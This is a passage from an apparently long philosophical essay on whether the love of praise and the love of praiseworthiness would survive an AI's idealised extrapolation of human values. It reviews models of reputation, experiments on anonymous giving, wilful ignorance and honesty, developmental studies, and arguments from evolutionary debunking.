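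The same comparisons give the general conditions. Let *a* be the value of an honest round, *w* the chance of another round, *p* the chance that the temptation is small, and *c*<sub>l</sub> and *c*<sub>h</sub> the small and large temptations. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, when *a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *p* *c*<sub>l</sub> + (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>h</sub>. Honest service must therefore be worth at least the average temptation, which is 4 in Nora's case. For a treasurer who looks and still never steals, it must be worth at least the large temptation, which is 12. Since honest service is worth 5, Nora can trust only a treasurer who doesn't look.

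Hoffman and colleagues argue that even if Nora's treasurer never looks, a small chance that he will makes it worth her while to watch for looking. They also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread by reproduction or imitation, starting from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies for each of 50 values of *a*. Cooperating without looking often emerged, but many populations ended in mutual distrust, where one side always defects and the other always leaves. Mutual distrust is an equilibrium under all conditions.

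In a variation of the game, the first player can look to see how likely the relationship is to continue. This is closer to Nora's case, because a person who doesn't look doesn't check whether anyone will be able to reward her. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that authentic altruism is possible, because people who attend only to the good they do for others win more trust than people who calculate. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) presents a related model in which not looking can make people more attractive as partners even when the game is not repeated.

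The envelope game depends on the strong assumption that nobody can look while appearing not to. Hoffman and colleagues defend it by noting that deliberation slows people's reactions and enlarges their pupils, and that the questions people ask reveal what they are weighing. But nobody sees these signs in a treasurer who can study the accounts alone at night, so he can look and still appear not to have looked.

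### Do people reward those who don't calculate?

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two economic game experiments. They measured calculation by whether participants checked the cost of helping, or by how long they took to decide. They reported that people calculated less when others could observe how they decided, and that uncalculating helpers really were more trustworthy.

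Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the cost-checking design with about 1,300 pairs of people. One member of each pair learned that a player had cheated another out of a fair share, and could pay to compensate the victim. The price was between nothing and ten pence, and the participant could find out exactly what it was before deciding. The other member then chose how much money to entrust to the first. The experimenters tripled this money, and the first participant chose what share to give back.

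When nobody would learn how they had decided, 78 per cent of participants checked the price, compared with 69 per cent when their partner would learn. Helpers who had not checked gave back 48.7 per cent of what they received, while those who had checked gave back 43.5 per cent. Not checking was therefore a real but weak sign of trustworthiness, and some people seem to have refrained from checking only because their partner would find out.

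Observers entrusted 63.4 per cent of their money to helpers who had not checked and 60.6 per cent to those who had. This difference could be due to chance, although it was larger and statistically significant among participants who understood the game best. People who refused to help received only about 29 per cent, so observers cared far more about whether someone had helped than about how that person had decided. In the envelope game, by contrast, Nora has to dismiss a treasurer merely for looking. The experiment is a weak test of that prediction, because only pence were at stake and there was no large temptation to betray anyone.

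One of the original findings also failed to replicate. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) retested one central result from each of 26 published online experiments, and 14 held up. The result from Jordan and colleagues did not, even though the new sample was larger (1,826 observations, up from 735). FORRT's online atlas of replications also lists the attempt as failed, in its entry *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. Holzmeister's team tested only one result from the 2016 paper, so the failure does not refute the whole paper, and Engeler and Raihani did reproduce the finding that people check costs less when others can see them do it. It remains doubtful that observers reward uncalculating people enough to explain why such people exist.

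### Choosing partners

In *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber rely on a different pressure, competition to be chosen as a partner. They suppose our ancestors could choose whom to work with, and so had to compete to be attractive partners. If two fishermen together catch ten fish and one demands seven, the other will leave for someone who offers five. A person who always accepts three gets exploited. Over many generations, this competition would favour people who want to divide gains fairly.

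A clever fisherman might try to be fair only when it affects his reputation. Baumard, André and Sperber answer that it is hard to tell which occasions are safe, and that one mistake can do lasting damage because people gossip. Suppose he gains 3 each time he cheats safely, and loses partnerships worth 100 when he misjudges an occasion. If he misjudges one occasion in twenty, he gains 57 for every 100 he loses, and would do better to be honest without calculating. If he misjudges only one in a hundred, he gains 297 for every 100 he loses, and does better by cheating. The argument therefore requires that others catch him often enough and have other partners to turn to when they do, but not that they can read his mind.

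This is a more plausible assumption than Frank's about faces or Hoffman's about looking, because people can judge one another by their records. *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness* (2022) describes past behaviour as perhaps the most immediate cue to how someone will behave, and reports that people who cooperate in one experimental game tend to cooperate in others. Experimenters have also found that people trust donors to charity more, and that in many cases the donors are more cooperative.

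A record of helping can also be informative because helping requires a sacrifice. *Cooperating to show that you care* (2021) models a person who may give something up to help someone, after which the recipient decides whether to trust the helper. In one equilibrium, everyone who helps later honors that trust, and everyone who refuses would betray it. Helping can separate the two groups when some people have a stake in the recipient's welfare. Suppose the helper gives up 2 and the recipient gains 10. A helper who shares in a quarter of the recipient's gains comes out 0.5 ahead, even before any benefit from being trusted. Someone with no stake loses 2, so she will help only if betraying the recipient later would gain her more than that. Helping is therefore a reliable sign of trustworthiness only when the gain from betrayal is small enough.

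These models improve on Smith's argument from what society needs, because partner choice gives the individual an advantage too. But none of them explains the love of praiseworthiness in particular, because selection for reliable conduct would favour any motive that produced it. A treasurer might leave the envelope shut because he wants to merit Nora's trust, because he cares about the patients, or because he believes God is watching.

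### Pride and the imagined audience

Psychologists have looked for traces of this history in how pride works. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues (2017) proposed that pride evolved to steer people toward whatever makes others value them. If so, the pride people expect to feel about an act should match how highly others would rate someone who did it. They tested this with 2,085 people in 16 countries, using 25 acts and traits. Some participants rated how proud each would make them, and others rated how favourably they would view someone else who had it. Within a country, the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Pride ratings in one country also correlated with how favourably people in other countries viewed the same acts and traits, at 0.75 on average.

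In 2018 Sznycer and other colleagues ran a similar study with 567 people in ten small-scale societies, including farming, herding and fishing communities. Pride again tracked what the local audience valued (a correlation of 0.66), but it tracked the values of the other communities much less closely (0.29).

The correlations fit Sznycer's theory, but they also fit Smith's account of emulation. If Nora and her neighbours all admire courage, she will be proud of being brave whether her pride is a prediction of their admiration or an expression of her own. To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases in which other people's opinion of a person doesn't match how that person acted.

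Theresa Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues (2018) created such a case for shame. Participants contributed money to a common pool and then learned whether the rest of the group wanted to keep playing with them, which the experimenters had decided at random. Rejected participants felt more ashamed, and even the most generous contributors tended to feel shame, while people who had contributed little felt no more of it than others. Robertson and colleagues concluded that other people's low opinion triggers shame, and one's own wrongdoing does not. Smith would have explained some of the generous players' distress differently, since a player who gave a lot and was still rejected might reasonably wonder what she had done wrong. The experiment is good evidence that shame responds to other people's opinions, but it doesn't show as clearly that shame responds to nothing else.

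Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that might work like brains, compares the brain to a reinforcement learner, a machine-learning system that learns to repeat whatever raises a numerical reward. Pain lowers the brain's reward, and eating when hungry raises it. In 2025 he proposed another innate component, Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant when people we like or admire seem to feel good about us and unpleasant when they seem to feel bad about us. He thinks that merely imagining their approval produces a fainter version of the same reward. Since this takes only a moment's attention, he guesses that many people do it thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and that we sometimes call this pride.

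Byrnes also uses the hypothesis to explain how people form their ideals. Suppose a man enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers and laugh at bookish people, he will probably think of walking as what he really wants and of reading as a weakness. With friends of the opposite taste, he would think the reverse. According to Byrnes, thinking about oneself usually involves seeing oneself from outside, so imagined approval makes some self-descriptions more pleasant than others. The effect extends to what people want to want and what they would change about themselves if they could.

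If the wish for praise helped form a person's self-ideal, that would complicate any extrapolation that uses the ideal to evaluate the wish. For example, Nora might want to be free of vanity because the people she admires look down on vain people. If an AI removed her wish for approval before consulting her ideal, the ideal might change too.

Byrnes presents much of the Approval Reward hypothesis as speculative. He attributes the reward to small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem that nobody has yet identified. Ordinary learning might also explain why imagined approval is pleasant, since children discover early that approval comes with good things. The hypothesis does not by itself explain why Smith's deserving man, unlike his liar, imagines an audience that knows the truth. Perhaps people learn to imagine informed audiences because real audiences often find out the truth.

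### The argument from origins

Someone who favours the removal view could use this history to revive Mandeville's suspicion in a Darwinian form:

1. People want praise, and want to deserve it, because these desires gave their ancestors better reputations.
2. A desire that exists because it served reputation is really a desire for reputation.
3. An extrapolation may discard any desire that is really for reputation.

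It would follow that an AI extrapolating Nora's wishes could discard both her wish for credit and her wish to merit it.

The historical premise is plausible but unproven. The models show how reputation could have produced these desires, and the studies of pride and shame suggest that it had some influence. Neither rules out other sources, such as sympathy between parents and children.

The inference from why a desire evolved to what it is "really" for is much weaker. Yudkowsky has long distinguished the evolutionary cause of a feeling from the motive of the person who has it. In a 2009 essay, he discussed a study in which Canadian adults estimated how much parents would grieve for children who died at different ages. The estimates rose and fell with children's reproductive prospects, but they matched those in a hunter-gatherer society better than those in Canada. If parents were calculating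 reproductive value, even unconsciously, they should have used their own society's figures. Yudkowsky concluded that selection shaped grief, but that parents love their children for the children's own sake.

Nora's wish to deserve praise may exist because honest people made good partners, but what she wants is to have built the clinic. Her wish for praise is about reputation, since she wants the town to think well of her, but she already knew that. The argument would expose something only if she secretly wanted the allies and other benefits that reputation brought her ancestors. The answers about posthumous rumours in Vonasch's study suggest that some people want more than those benefits.

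A more careful debunking argument involves no claims about hidden motives. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the standard form with a story adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any justification for it. Evolutionary debunkers say that natural selection acted like the pill, shaping our values without tracking any truth about what is valuable, and that our values therefore lack justification.

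If selection would have made people want honour whether or not it was good, their wanting it is poor evidence that it is good. That would weaken one defence of the esteem view, because Aristotle supported his high ranking of honour partly by pointing to how much people want it. Other defences, such as Honneth's claim that self-respect depends on relationships of mutual recognition, do not rely on how much people want honour.

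The argument has less force against the wish itself because a wish, unlike a belief, does not have to track any facts. People probably like fatty food because fat kept their ancestors alive, but nobody thinks this is a reason to refuse Nora cheese on her pizza. Dale and Saad distinguish aligning an AI with what people prefer, or would prefer under improved conditions, from aligning it with what is actually good. An AI of the first kind can count Nora's wish for credit just because she has it and would keep it. But they warn that preferences often have moral content, so an argument against a moral belief can affect preferences too. Nora may want credit because she believes the town owes it to her. If she came to doubt that anyone can owe praise, her wish might weaken.

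Whether selection failed to track moral truth, as the debunkers claim, also depends on what moral truth is. Dale and Saad describe Sharon Street's view that moral facts depend on the attitudes of the people who make moral judgments. They compare morality on this view to etiquette, where it would be silly to complain that our attitudes fail to match some independent standard of good manners. If the value of being esteemed depends in this way on what people care about, its evolutionary origin explains that value without discrediting it.

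### Whether compassion would go too

If selection for reputation discredited a desire, it would discredit kindness to strangers as well as the wish for praise. On the partner-choice and signalling models, such kindness may have spread partly because it made kind people trustworthy. If any origin in reproductive advantage discredited a desire, it would also discredit parental love and compassion, which Darwin traced to the same instinct of sympathy as the love of praise. Nora's wish that the patients recover would then be no less suspect than her wish for a plaque. Dale and Saad note that some philosophers reject evolutionary debunking because it overgeneralizes in this way.

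A debunker can reply with an argument that targets only some values, which Dale and Saad call a local argument. They cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undercuts egoistic values but not universal benevolence. On their view, selection readily explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but not why anyone would conclude that a stranger's good matters just as much. If they are right, an extrapolation could keep Nora's concern for the patients and drop her concern for her reputation.

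The models of reputation make that line hard to draw. Hoffman and colleagues offer an explanation of the kind of altruism that selection seemed unable to produce, including the readiness to die for others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument depends on whether reason alone could still lead someone to impartial benevolence, whatever selection did. Perhaps it could, but reason might also lead someone to want to deserve praise. A person who thinks carefully about the difference between merit and reputation might come to care about merit, even if her ancestors cared about it because it won them partners.

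The removal view appeals to people who admire those who do good without thinking about applause. On the envelope model, we admire such people because they make safe partners. If an origin in reputation discredits a value, it also discredits the debunker's own preference for pure motives, which makes the wish for praise look shabby.

Even an unsound debunking argument can matter in practice, because people may reasonably be unsure whether it is sound. Dale and Saad favour handling such uncertainty with a parliamentary approach, in which rival moral views all influence what an AI does. Someone who thought there was a one-in-four chance that evolution discredits the value of esteem could give that value less weight but still some. They also point out that an AI might change its own values in response to such an argument, whether or not the argument was correct. An AI that dropped Nora's wish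 for credit because of where it came from would need another reason to keep caring whether her patients got well.

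## Whether people care about deserving praise when nobody will know

Neither the models of reputation nor good conduct in public shows that anyone has Smith's wish to deserve praise. Experimenters have therefore studied what people do when nobody can see them, or when observers cannot tell what they chose.

### What a good act is worth to the person who does it

The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, separate the motives that these experiments try to isolate. In a simplified form of their model, a good act is worth

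*v* − *c* + *x*(*R*<sub>1</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>)

to the person who does it. Here *v* is how much she cares about the act itself, *c* is what it costs her, and *x* is its visibility, from 0 if nobody will find out to 1 if everyone will. *R*<sub>1</sub> is the value to her of what observers would conclude about her character if she did it, and *R*<sub>0</sub> the value of what they would conclude if she did not. She acts when the total is above zero.

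Suppose a donor values a gift to Nora's clinic at 4, the gift costs her 6, and the improvement in her neighbours' opinion of her would be worth 5 to her. Her net benefit from giving is 3 if everyone will know and −2 if nobody will, so she gives only in the first case. On a scale from 0 (nobody will know) to 1 (everyone will know), she gives if visibility is above 0.4. A neighbour who faces the same cost but values the gift at 7 gives even if nobody will know.

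How observers judge an act depends on who else would have done it. Suppose 40 of the town's 100 households would give in secret, and another 40 would give only if donors' names went up on the wall. If the names go up, 80 households give, but only half of them care about the clinic, and an observer reading the names can't tell which. Publicity therefore brings in more gifts but makes each one weaker evidence of generosity. According to Bénabou and Tirole, people widely consider anonymous donations the most admirable, yet these typically make up less than 1 per cent of the total. They also cite a study of Switzerland's introduction of postal voting, which made voting easier but hid who had voted. Turnout did not rise overall, and it fell in small communes.

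In the model, *v* includes both concern for the result and a "joy of giving" that makes people value their own contribution above someone else's. The model has no separate term for Smith's wish to deserve praise. That wish doesn't depend on visibility, so it would have to be part of *v*, along with Nora's concern for the patients. If people are generous when *x* is zero, they want something besides other people's approval, but they may simply want to help.

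Bénabou and Tirole also interpret the formula in a second way. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so they later judge their own character by their actions. The observer is then the person's own later self, and *x* is the chance that she will have forgotten her motive. This *x* can be high even for an act that no one else hears about.

### When observers cannot tell

In *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) varied what an audience could conclude in the dictator game, where one person (the dictator) divides a sum of money with a partner who has no say. Each dictator had 20 dollars, and at the end everyone in the room learned who the dictators were and what each partner had received. In some rounds, however, chance could overrule the dictator and give the partner either 1 dollar or 19, with equal probability. The audience knew how often this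 happened but not whether it had happened in a particular case.

When chance never took over, 69 per cent of dictators split the money equally and 3 per cent gave 1 dollar. When chance decided three rounds in four, 34 per cent of those whose own choice counted split it equally and 48 per cent gave 1 dollar. In another group, chance gave the partner either nothing or everything. The selfish choice in that group was to give nothing, and nobody gave exactly 1 dollar. Dictators in the main group therefore seem to have given a dollar only because they could blame that sum on chance.

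With about 30 dictators in each group, the percentages are rough, but the change was large and Andreoni and Bernheim had predicted it. The 34 per cent who kept splitting equally could still get credit for being fair. Chance could hide a selfish choice, but it never produced an equal split, so anyone who saw one knew that the dictator had chosen it. These dictators may have loved deserved praise, and the experiment cannot show whether they would have been fair without it.

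### Paying to leave quietly

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, came closer to removing the audience. Their dictators divided 10 dollars with an anonymous partner. After each dictator had decided, but before the partner had heard about the game, the experimenters unexpectedly offered the dictator 9 dollars to leave. If the dictator accepted, the partner would get nothing and never learn that there had been money to divide.

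A dictator who cares only about money should refuse to leave with 9 dollars, because staying and keeping all 10 pays more. One who also cares about the partner should refuse too, because staying, keeping 9 and giving 1 gives the partner more and the dictator the same amount. Yet 20 of 61 dictators left, including 17 of the 43 who had just decided to give something.

To explain this, Dana and colleagues suggest that a dictator loses something whenever her gift differs from what she thinks the partner expects. Suppose she believes the partner expects 5 dollars, and each dollar of difference bothers her as much as losing 50 cents. Keeping everything is then worth 7.50 to her, sharing equally is worth 5, and leaving is worth the full 9, because a partner who knows nothing expects nothing. If each dollar of difference bothers her as much as losing 2 dollars, she will share equally when she has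 to play but still prefer to leave. Dana and colleagues compare such people to someone who crosses the street to avoid a beggar.

In a second version of the game, partners never learned where the money came from. Any gift arrived with a note thanking them for their time and mentioning an additional payment. Only 1 of 24 dictators paid to leave this private game. This rules out several other explanations of leaving, such as wanting to escape a difficult choice or taking the offer merely because the experimenters had made it, since those reasons would have applied in the private game too.

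The private game also gives some evidence of a motive that does not depend on an audience. Thirteen of the 24 dictators (54 per cent) gave something, although their partners could not have known that anyone had given. If the dictators had cared only about their partners' expectations, they would all have kept the money. The average gift was 1.79 dollars, compared with 2.67 in the ordinary game played alongside it, but the difference could easily be due to chance in such small groups.

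The experimenters still handed over the gifts, so a dictator could have had them in mind. In *Giving in Dictator Games*, Koch and Normann (2006) addressed this by comparing two games in which the experimenters could not connect gifts with givers either. In one of them, the recipients did not even know they were part of an experiment. Andreoni and Bernheim cite the study as evidence that what recipients might think has only a small effect on giving when the recipients are far enough removed from the giver. They also note that people generally give less when experimenters cannot identify them. An audience therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the generosity seen in laboratories.

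### Thinking well of oneself

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues found that many people who were given a private way to be fair used it to look fair without being so. In a 1997 experiment, participants had to assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win a prize, and the other was dull. The experimenters supplied a coin and mentioned that most people thought flipping it was the fairest method. Ten of the 20 participants flipped it in private, and nine of those ten assigned themselves the better task. By chance, at least nine of ten flips would favour the flipper only about 1% of the time. Those who flipped the coin also rated their own conduct as more moral than the other participants rated theirs.

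A later experiment makes it less likely that the participants were thinking only of what the experimenters would believe. Batson and his colleagues placed some participants in front of a mirror, which makes people think about themselves without adding an observer. About half of those who flipped the coin took the better task, as would be expected if they obeyed it. These studies were small by current standards, so the exact proportions deserve little weight.

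Batson's coin-flippers seem to have wanted to think of themselves as fair. This third motive is easy to confuse with Smith's love of praiseworthiness because both can lead a person to do good in secret. But a flattering mistake can satisfy the wish to think well of oneself, but not the wish to deserve praise, as when Nora never learned that the mayor had replaced her stolen donation. The two motives should therefore lead to different behaviour when a person can choose how much to find out.

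| Situation | Love of praise | Wish to think well of oneself | Love of praiseworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people will know what she does | reason to do good | reason to do good | reason to do good |
| Only she will know | no reason | reason to do good | reason to do good |
| Only she will know, and she can avoid learning whether her choice harms anyone | no reason to find out | reason not to find out | reason to find out |

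Suppose Nora can staff the clinic cheaply by hiring a nurse from a poor village nearby, but she suspects the village has no other nurse. If she wants to deserve her neighbours' admiration, she has a reason to ask whether it does, though she has a reason to avoid asking if all she wants is to keep feeling generous.

### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had dictators choose between taking 6 dollars and taking 5. In the ordinary version, taking 6 left the partner with 1 dollar and taking 5 left the partner with 5, and about three quarters of dictators took 5. In another version, dictators did not know at first what the partner would get. Taking 6 was as likely to be better for the partner as worse, and dictators could find out which at no cost by clicking a button, but nearly half did not. When taking 6 did hurt the partner, fewer than four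 in ten dictators took 5.

Dana, Weber and Kuang also ran a version of their experiment that divided responsibility instead of limiting information. *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes the setup, with two dictators, Alice and Bob, and a third person, Cindy. Cindy got the bad outcome only if both dictators chose selfishly, so neither could be singled out for blame. Each was much more likely to choose selfishly than when deciding alone.

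Many researchers have since repeated the button experiment, and *Ignorance by choice*, a meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, combines the results from 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty per cent avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could stay ignorant than when they knew the consequences. Those who chose to find out were about 7 points more generous than people whom the experimenters told, which suggests that more altruistic participants were more likely to look.

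*Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2013) shows how deliberate ignorance can protect a person's self-image even though she knows she refused to look. Suppose regarding herself as kind is worth 8 to a woman, being someone who never asked is worth 5, and knowing that she has done harm is worth 0. Avoiding the harm would mean giving up money worth 7 to her. If she asks and learns that taking the money does harm, she will refuse it and end up with 1, since that is better than 0. If she learns that it does no harm, she can take the money and still regard herself as kind, which gives her 8. When both answers are equally likely, asking is worth 4.5 on average, less than the 5 she gets by not asking, so she would pay up to 0.5 to stay ignorant.

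In this example, she can truthfully tell herself that she would have done the right thing if she had known. *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), the published version of the paper, presents this as the purpose of the excuse. The argument also implies that ignorance is useful only before a decision, because afterwards a person can satisfy her curiosity without having to give anything up.

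Grossman and van der Weele tested both implications. In one experiment, some dictators could look at their partner's payoffs before deciding, and others only after committing to a choice for each possible case. People who cared only about outcomes would have been more eager to look beforehand, when the information could still help them decide, but more people looked afterwards. In the other experiment, some dictators paid to avoid the information. Laziness doesn't explain either result well, since looking took the same effort before and after the decision, and laziness is no reason to pay to stay ignorant. The partners could not see whether the dictators had looked, so a wish for the partners' good opinion doesn't explain the results either.

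Self-image probably accounts for less of this ignorance than the early experiments suggested. Exley and Kessler (2023) compared the usual choice with a very similar one in which people's image, to themselves or to others, was not at stake. Image concerns led some people to avoid information, but considerably fewer than expected. Many people don't press the button because they are inattentive or keep the default. The 40 per cent in the meta-analysis should therefore not be taken as the share of people who deceive themselves.

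Grossman and van der Weele suggest that the inner observer in their model resembles Smith's imagined spectator. Unlike Smith's spectator, the model's observer knows only what the person has allowed herself to find out, so she can gain its approval by avoiding evidence. Smith also recognised this kind of self-deceit, which he called the source of "half the disorders of human life" and treated as a failure to see oneself as the impartial spectator would. Other people do not always correct this failure. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a philosophical study of these experiments, points out that people find it much easier to maintain a biased belief when all their peers share it.

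Wilful ignorance is nevertheless weak evidence against the love of praiseworthiness. A person who did not care at all whether she was good could look at the payoffs, take the 6 dollars and feel nothing. The woman in the example avoids the facts because they would move her to act. She may have both desires, but her wish to deserve praise may be too weak to make her look at the facts, even though she could not ignore it once she knew them.

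### Honesty that helps nobody

All these experiments involve a partner who gains or loses, so the people who behave well may do so out of kindness. Die-roll experiments largely rule out that explanation, because a lie takes money only from the research budget. In the standard version, a participant rolls a die where nobody else can see it and reports the number, and higher numbers pay more. The experimenters cannot catch an individual liar, but they can compare the whole group's reports with what chance would produce.

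Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined data from 90 studies of this kind in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019). On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The economists then ran new experiments to find out why, and concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. These are close to Smith's two desires, applied to honesty. The wish to be seen as honest shows in people's reluctance to report the highest number, which looks suspicious even when it is true.

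Wanting to be honest could still mean wanting to think of oneself as honest. But in the die experiments it is harder to keep that opinion by staying ignorant, because someone who rolls a two and reports a five has already seen the two. These experiments therefore distinguish Smith's second desire, the desire to deserve praise, from kindness and largely from love of praise. The ignorance experiments can distinguish it from the wish to think well of oneself, but not from kindness, since anyone who cares about the partner also has a reason to click the button. No single experiment separates it from both kindness and that wish, but together the results make it more likely than not that some people have the desire. They also suggest that in many of these people it is weaker than their public conduct implies.

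### Habit or conviction

People bring to an anonymous experiment habits they formed over a lifetime of being watched. Jillian Jordan and David Rand argue in *Signaling When No One Is Watching* (2020) that people follow a rule of thumb that their reputation is usually at stake, even when it isn't. If so, what looks like a wish to deserve praise could be a habitual wish for praise. Dana and colleagues suggest something similar about the dictators in their experiment, and borrow an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. Most people would not pick their noses in view of a passing train, even though the passengers will never see them again.

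In Jordan and Rand's anonymous online experiments, thousands of participants learned that someone had behaved selfishly, and some could also share money with a third person. Those who could share were less outraged and paid less to punish the selfish person. In ordinary life, sharing shows directly that a person is trustworthy, so people who can share have less to gain from showing it through anger at selfishness. The participants seem to have reacted as if their reputations were at stake, even though nobody would know who they were.

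In Jordan and Rand's experiments on costly punishment, the pattern appeared mainly among people who tend not to deliberate. This is what one would expect of a rule of thumb, but it means the explanation may not apply to people who deliberate more. It also may not apply to giving or telling the truth, since people may have different reasons for doing these than for punishing selfishness.

If people behave well in private only out of habit, they should behave worse when they have time to notice that nobody is watching. In 2012 Rand and two colleagues reported that people contributed more to a common fund when they had to decide quickly, which suggested that generosity was the habit and selfishness came from reflection. But 21 laboratories repeated one of these experiments in 2017 and found no such effect when they counted everyone who took part, including the many who missed the deadline. The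 habit should also weaken as people gain experience of being anonymous. Contributions to common funds do usually fall over many anonymous rounds, but players also learn in those rounds that others are contributing less than they are, and many cut back for that reason.

Dana and colleagues' private game is some evidence against the habit explanation. When the partner did not know about the game, nearly all the dictators stopped paying to leave. They had evidently noticed that the partner would have no opinion of them, and more than half still gave. However, the dictators in the ordinary game were already anonymous, so their partners' disappointment could not have harmed them. Paying a dollar to avoid it looks like the kind of habit that Elster's example illustrates, or like a wish for good opinion that no longer depends on any benefit.

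Better evidence would come from situations in which habit and conviction lead people to do different things. A person trained by observers learns to respond well to visible requests, but gets much less practice in looking for duties nobody has mentioned or checking whether she deserves the credit everyone already gives her. An experimenter could privately offer participants a chance to learn whether praise they had received was a mistake, at a small cost and with no benefit to anyone else. Wanting to deserve praise would be a reason to accept, wanting to think well of oneself would be a reason to decline, and a habit of responding to requests would favor neither. To rule out curiosity, the experimenter would also have to offer facts unrelated to merit.

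A conviction can also begin as a habit. Aristotle thought people become just by doing just acts, and Sivertsen reads Smith as saying that the wish to deserve praise grows out of the wish to receive it.

### Children who know what is fair

If people learn to care about deserving praise, children should know what others approve of before they are willing to give something up to do it. In *Knowing What I Should, Doing What I Want* (2012), Tehila Kogut found that young children understood that they ought to share but kept more than their share. In *I Should but I Won't* (2013), Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris had children aged three to eight divide stickers. Even the three-year-olds said that they and other children should share equally, but children did not do so until they were seven or eight.

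Smith, Blake and Harris tested whether the younger children had meant to be fair but given in to temptation. They asked another group of children to predict their own behaviour. Those aged three to six correctly predicted that they would favour themselves, so they had not simply overestimated their willpower. Scores on a test of self-control did not explain the change with age either. The researchers concluded that children know the rule early and give it more weight as they grow older.

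The extra weight could come from caring more about being fair or about appearing fair. Alex Shaw and colleagues tried to separate these in *Children Develop a Veil of Fairness* (2014). Most six- to eight-year-olds were fair when an adult knew what they were choosing, but fewer were when they could be unfair and still appear fair to the adult. In another experiment, children from six to eleven had to assign a good prize and a bad one, and could flip a coin in private to decide. Older children were much more likely to flip the coin, but they got the good prize just as often as the younger ones and, like Batson's adults, more often than chance would predict.

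These studies fit the view that children learn to care about fairness by living among people who judge them. Some older children stayed fair even when they could have got away with being unfair, so the studies do not show that older children care only about appearances.

Research on infants once seemed to support a more inborn moral sense. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden figure trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Given a choice between the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Other laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment got mixed results.

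The ManyBabies consortium then organised a much larger test, which Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested more than a thousand infants, and the analysis included 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Of these, 49 per cent chose the helper, about what one would expect if they had picked at random. The preference may appear later, or be too weak for this method to detect, but the original experiment no longer provides good evidence that infants have it.

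Even a successful replication would have been little evidence about the love of praiseworthiness. A baby who reaches for the helper may like helpers without wanting to be one, and by emulation Smith meant wanting to be one. The failure to replicate still removes evidence that Hanley's side could have used in the dispute over which desire comes first. If people naturally wish to deserve praise before society can teach them to want approval, no one has yet observed that wish in infants. It could still develop naturally later, but by the age when children begin to share fairly at their own expense, they have also had years of praise and blame.

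## Whether the wish for esteem survives fuller knowledge and reflection

By adulthood most people want praise, and some also want to deserve it. Nora's three desires fare differently under the four conditions an extrapolation would apply.

| Condition | Love of praise | Love of deserved praise | Love of praiseworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora learns the facts about the clinic | survives, unless she enjoyed the praise only because she believed it | survives, but she loses interest in thanks for what she didn't do | survives, though she may find that she never got what she wanted |
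| Nora learns why she has the desire | depends on her history | probably survives, perhaps weaker | probably survives |
| Nora compares the desire with her self-ideal | depends on the person | depends on the person, though fewer people would object to it | survives in almost anyone who has it |
| Nora decides whether the desire should count | depends on the person and the decision | depends on the person and the decision | probably yes |

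### What Nora learns about the praise

Suppose Nora learns that the accountant stole her donation and the mayor replaced it. She still wants to be praiseworthy, though this wish turns out to be unmet. She also still wants the praise she deserves, so she no longer wants thanks for the building, but she could fairly want some for having given the money.

The news need not affect Nora's love of praise. Fred stops wanting box A when he learns that it is empty, because all he wanted was the diamond. But the love of praise is a desire for admiration, and the town does admire Nora. Smith thought undeserved praise ought to mortify us, yet his liar goes on enjoying it. So more knowledge doesn't turn the love of praise into the love of deserved praise. Someone who holds the conditional view needs a further reason to discard the wish for undeserved praise, such as Nora's own ideal.

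Other facts would matter even to a person who cared only about praise. If the town had been pretending, Nora would learn, like the deceived businessman, that she never had the good opinion she wanted. She might also learn how little attention people pay. In a study published in 2000, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich and two colleagues had students wear a T-shirt showing the singer Barry Manilow and walk into a room of other students. The wearers guessed that about half the others could say who was on the shirt, but only about a quarter could. If Nora overestimates her audience as badly, far fewer people read her plaque than she thinks. Learning this would give her a reason to spend less on plaques, but she may want admiration as much as before.

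### What Nora learns about herself

Greater self-knowledge can undermine a desire by exposing the motive behind it. Arbital gives the example of someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he is acting out of goodness. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and would change his mind. In his 2021 essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines Betty, who is passionate about a cause. She would reject the passion if she knew it came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers.

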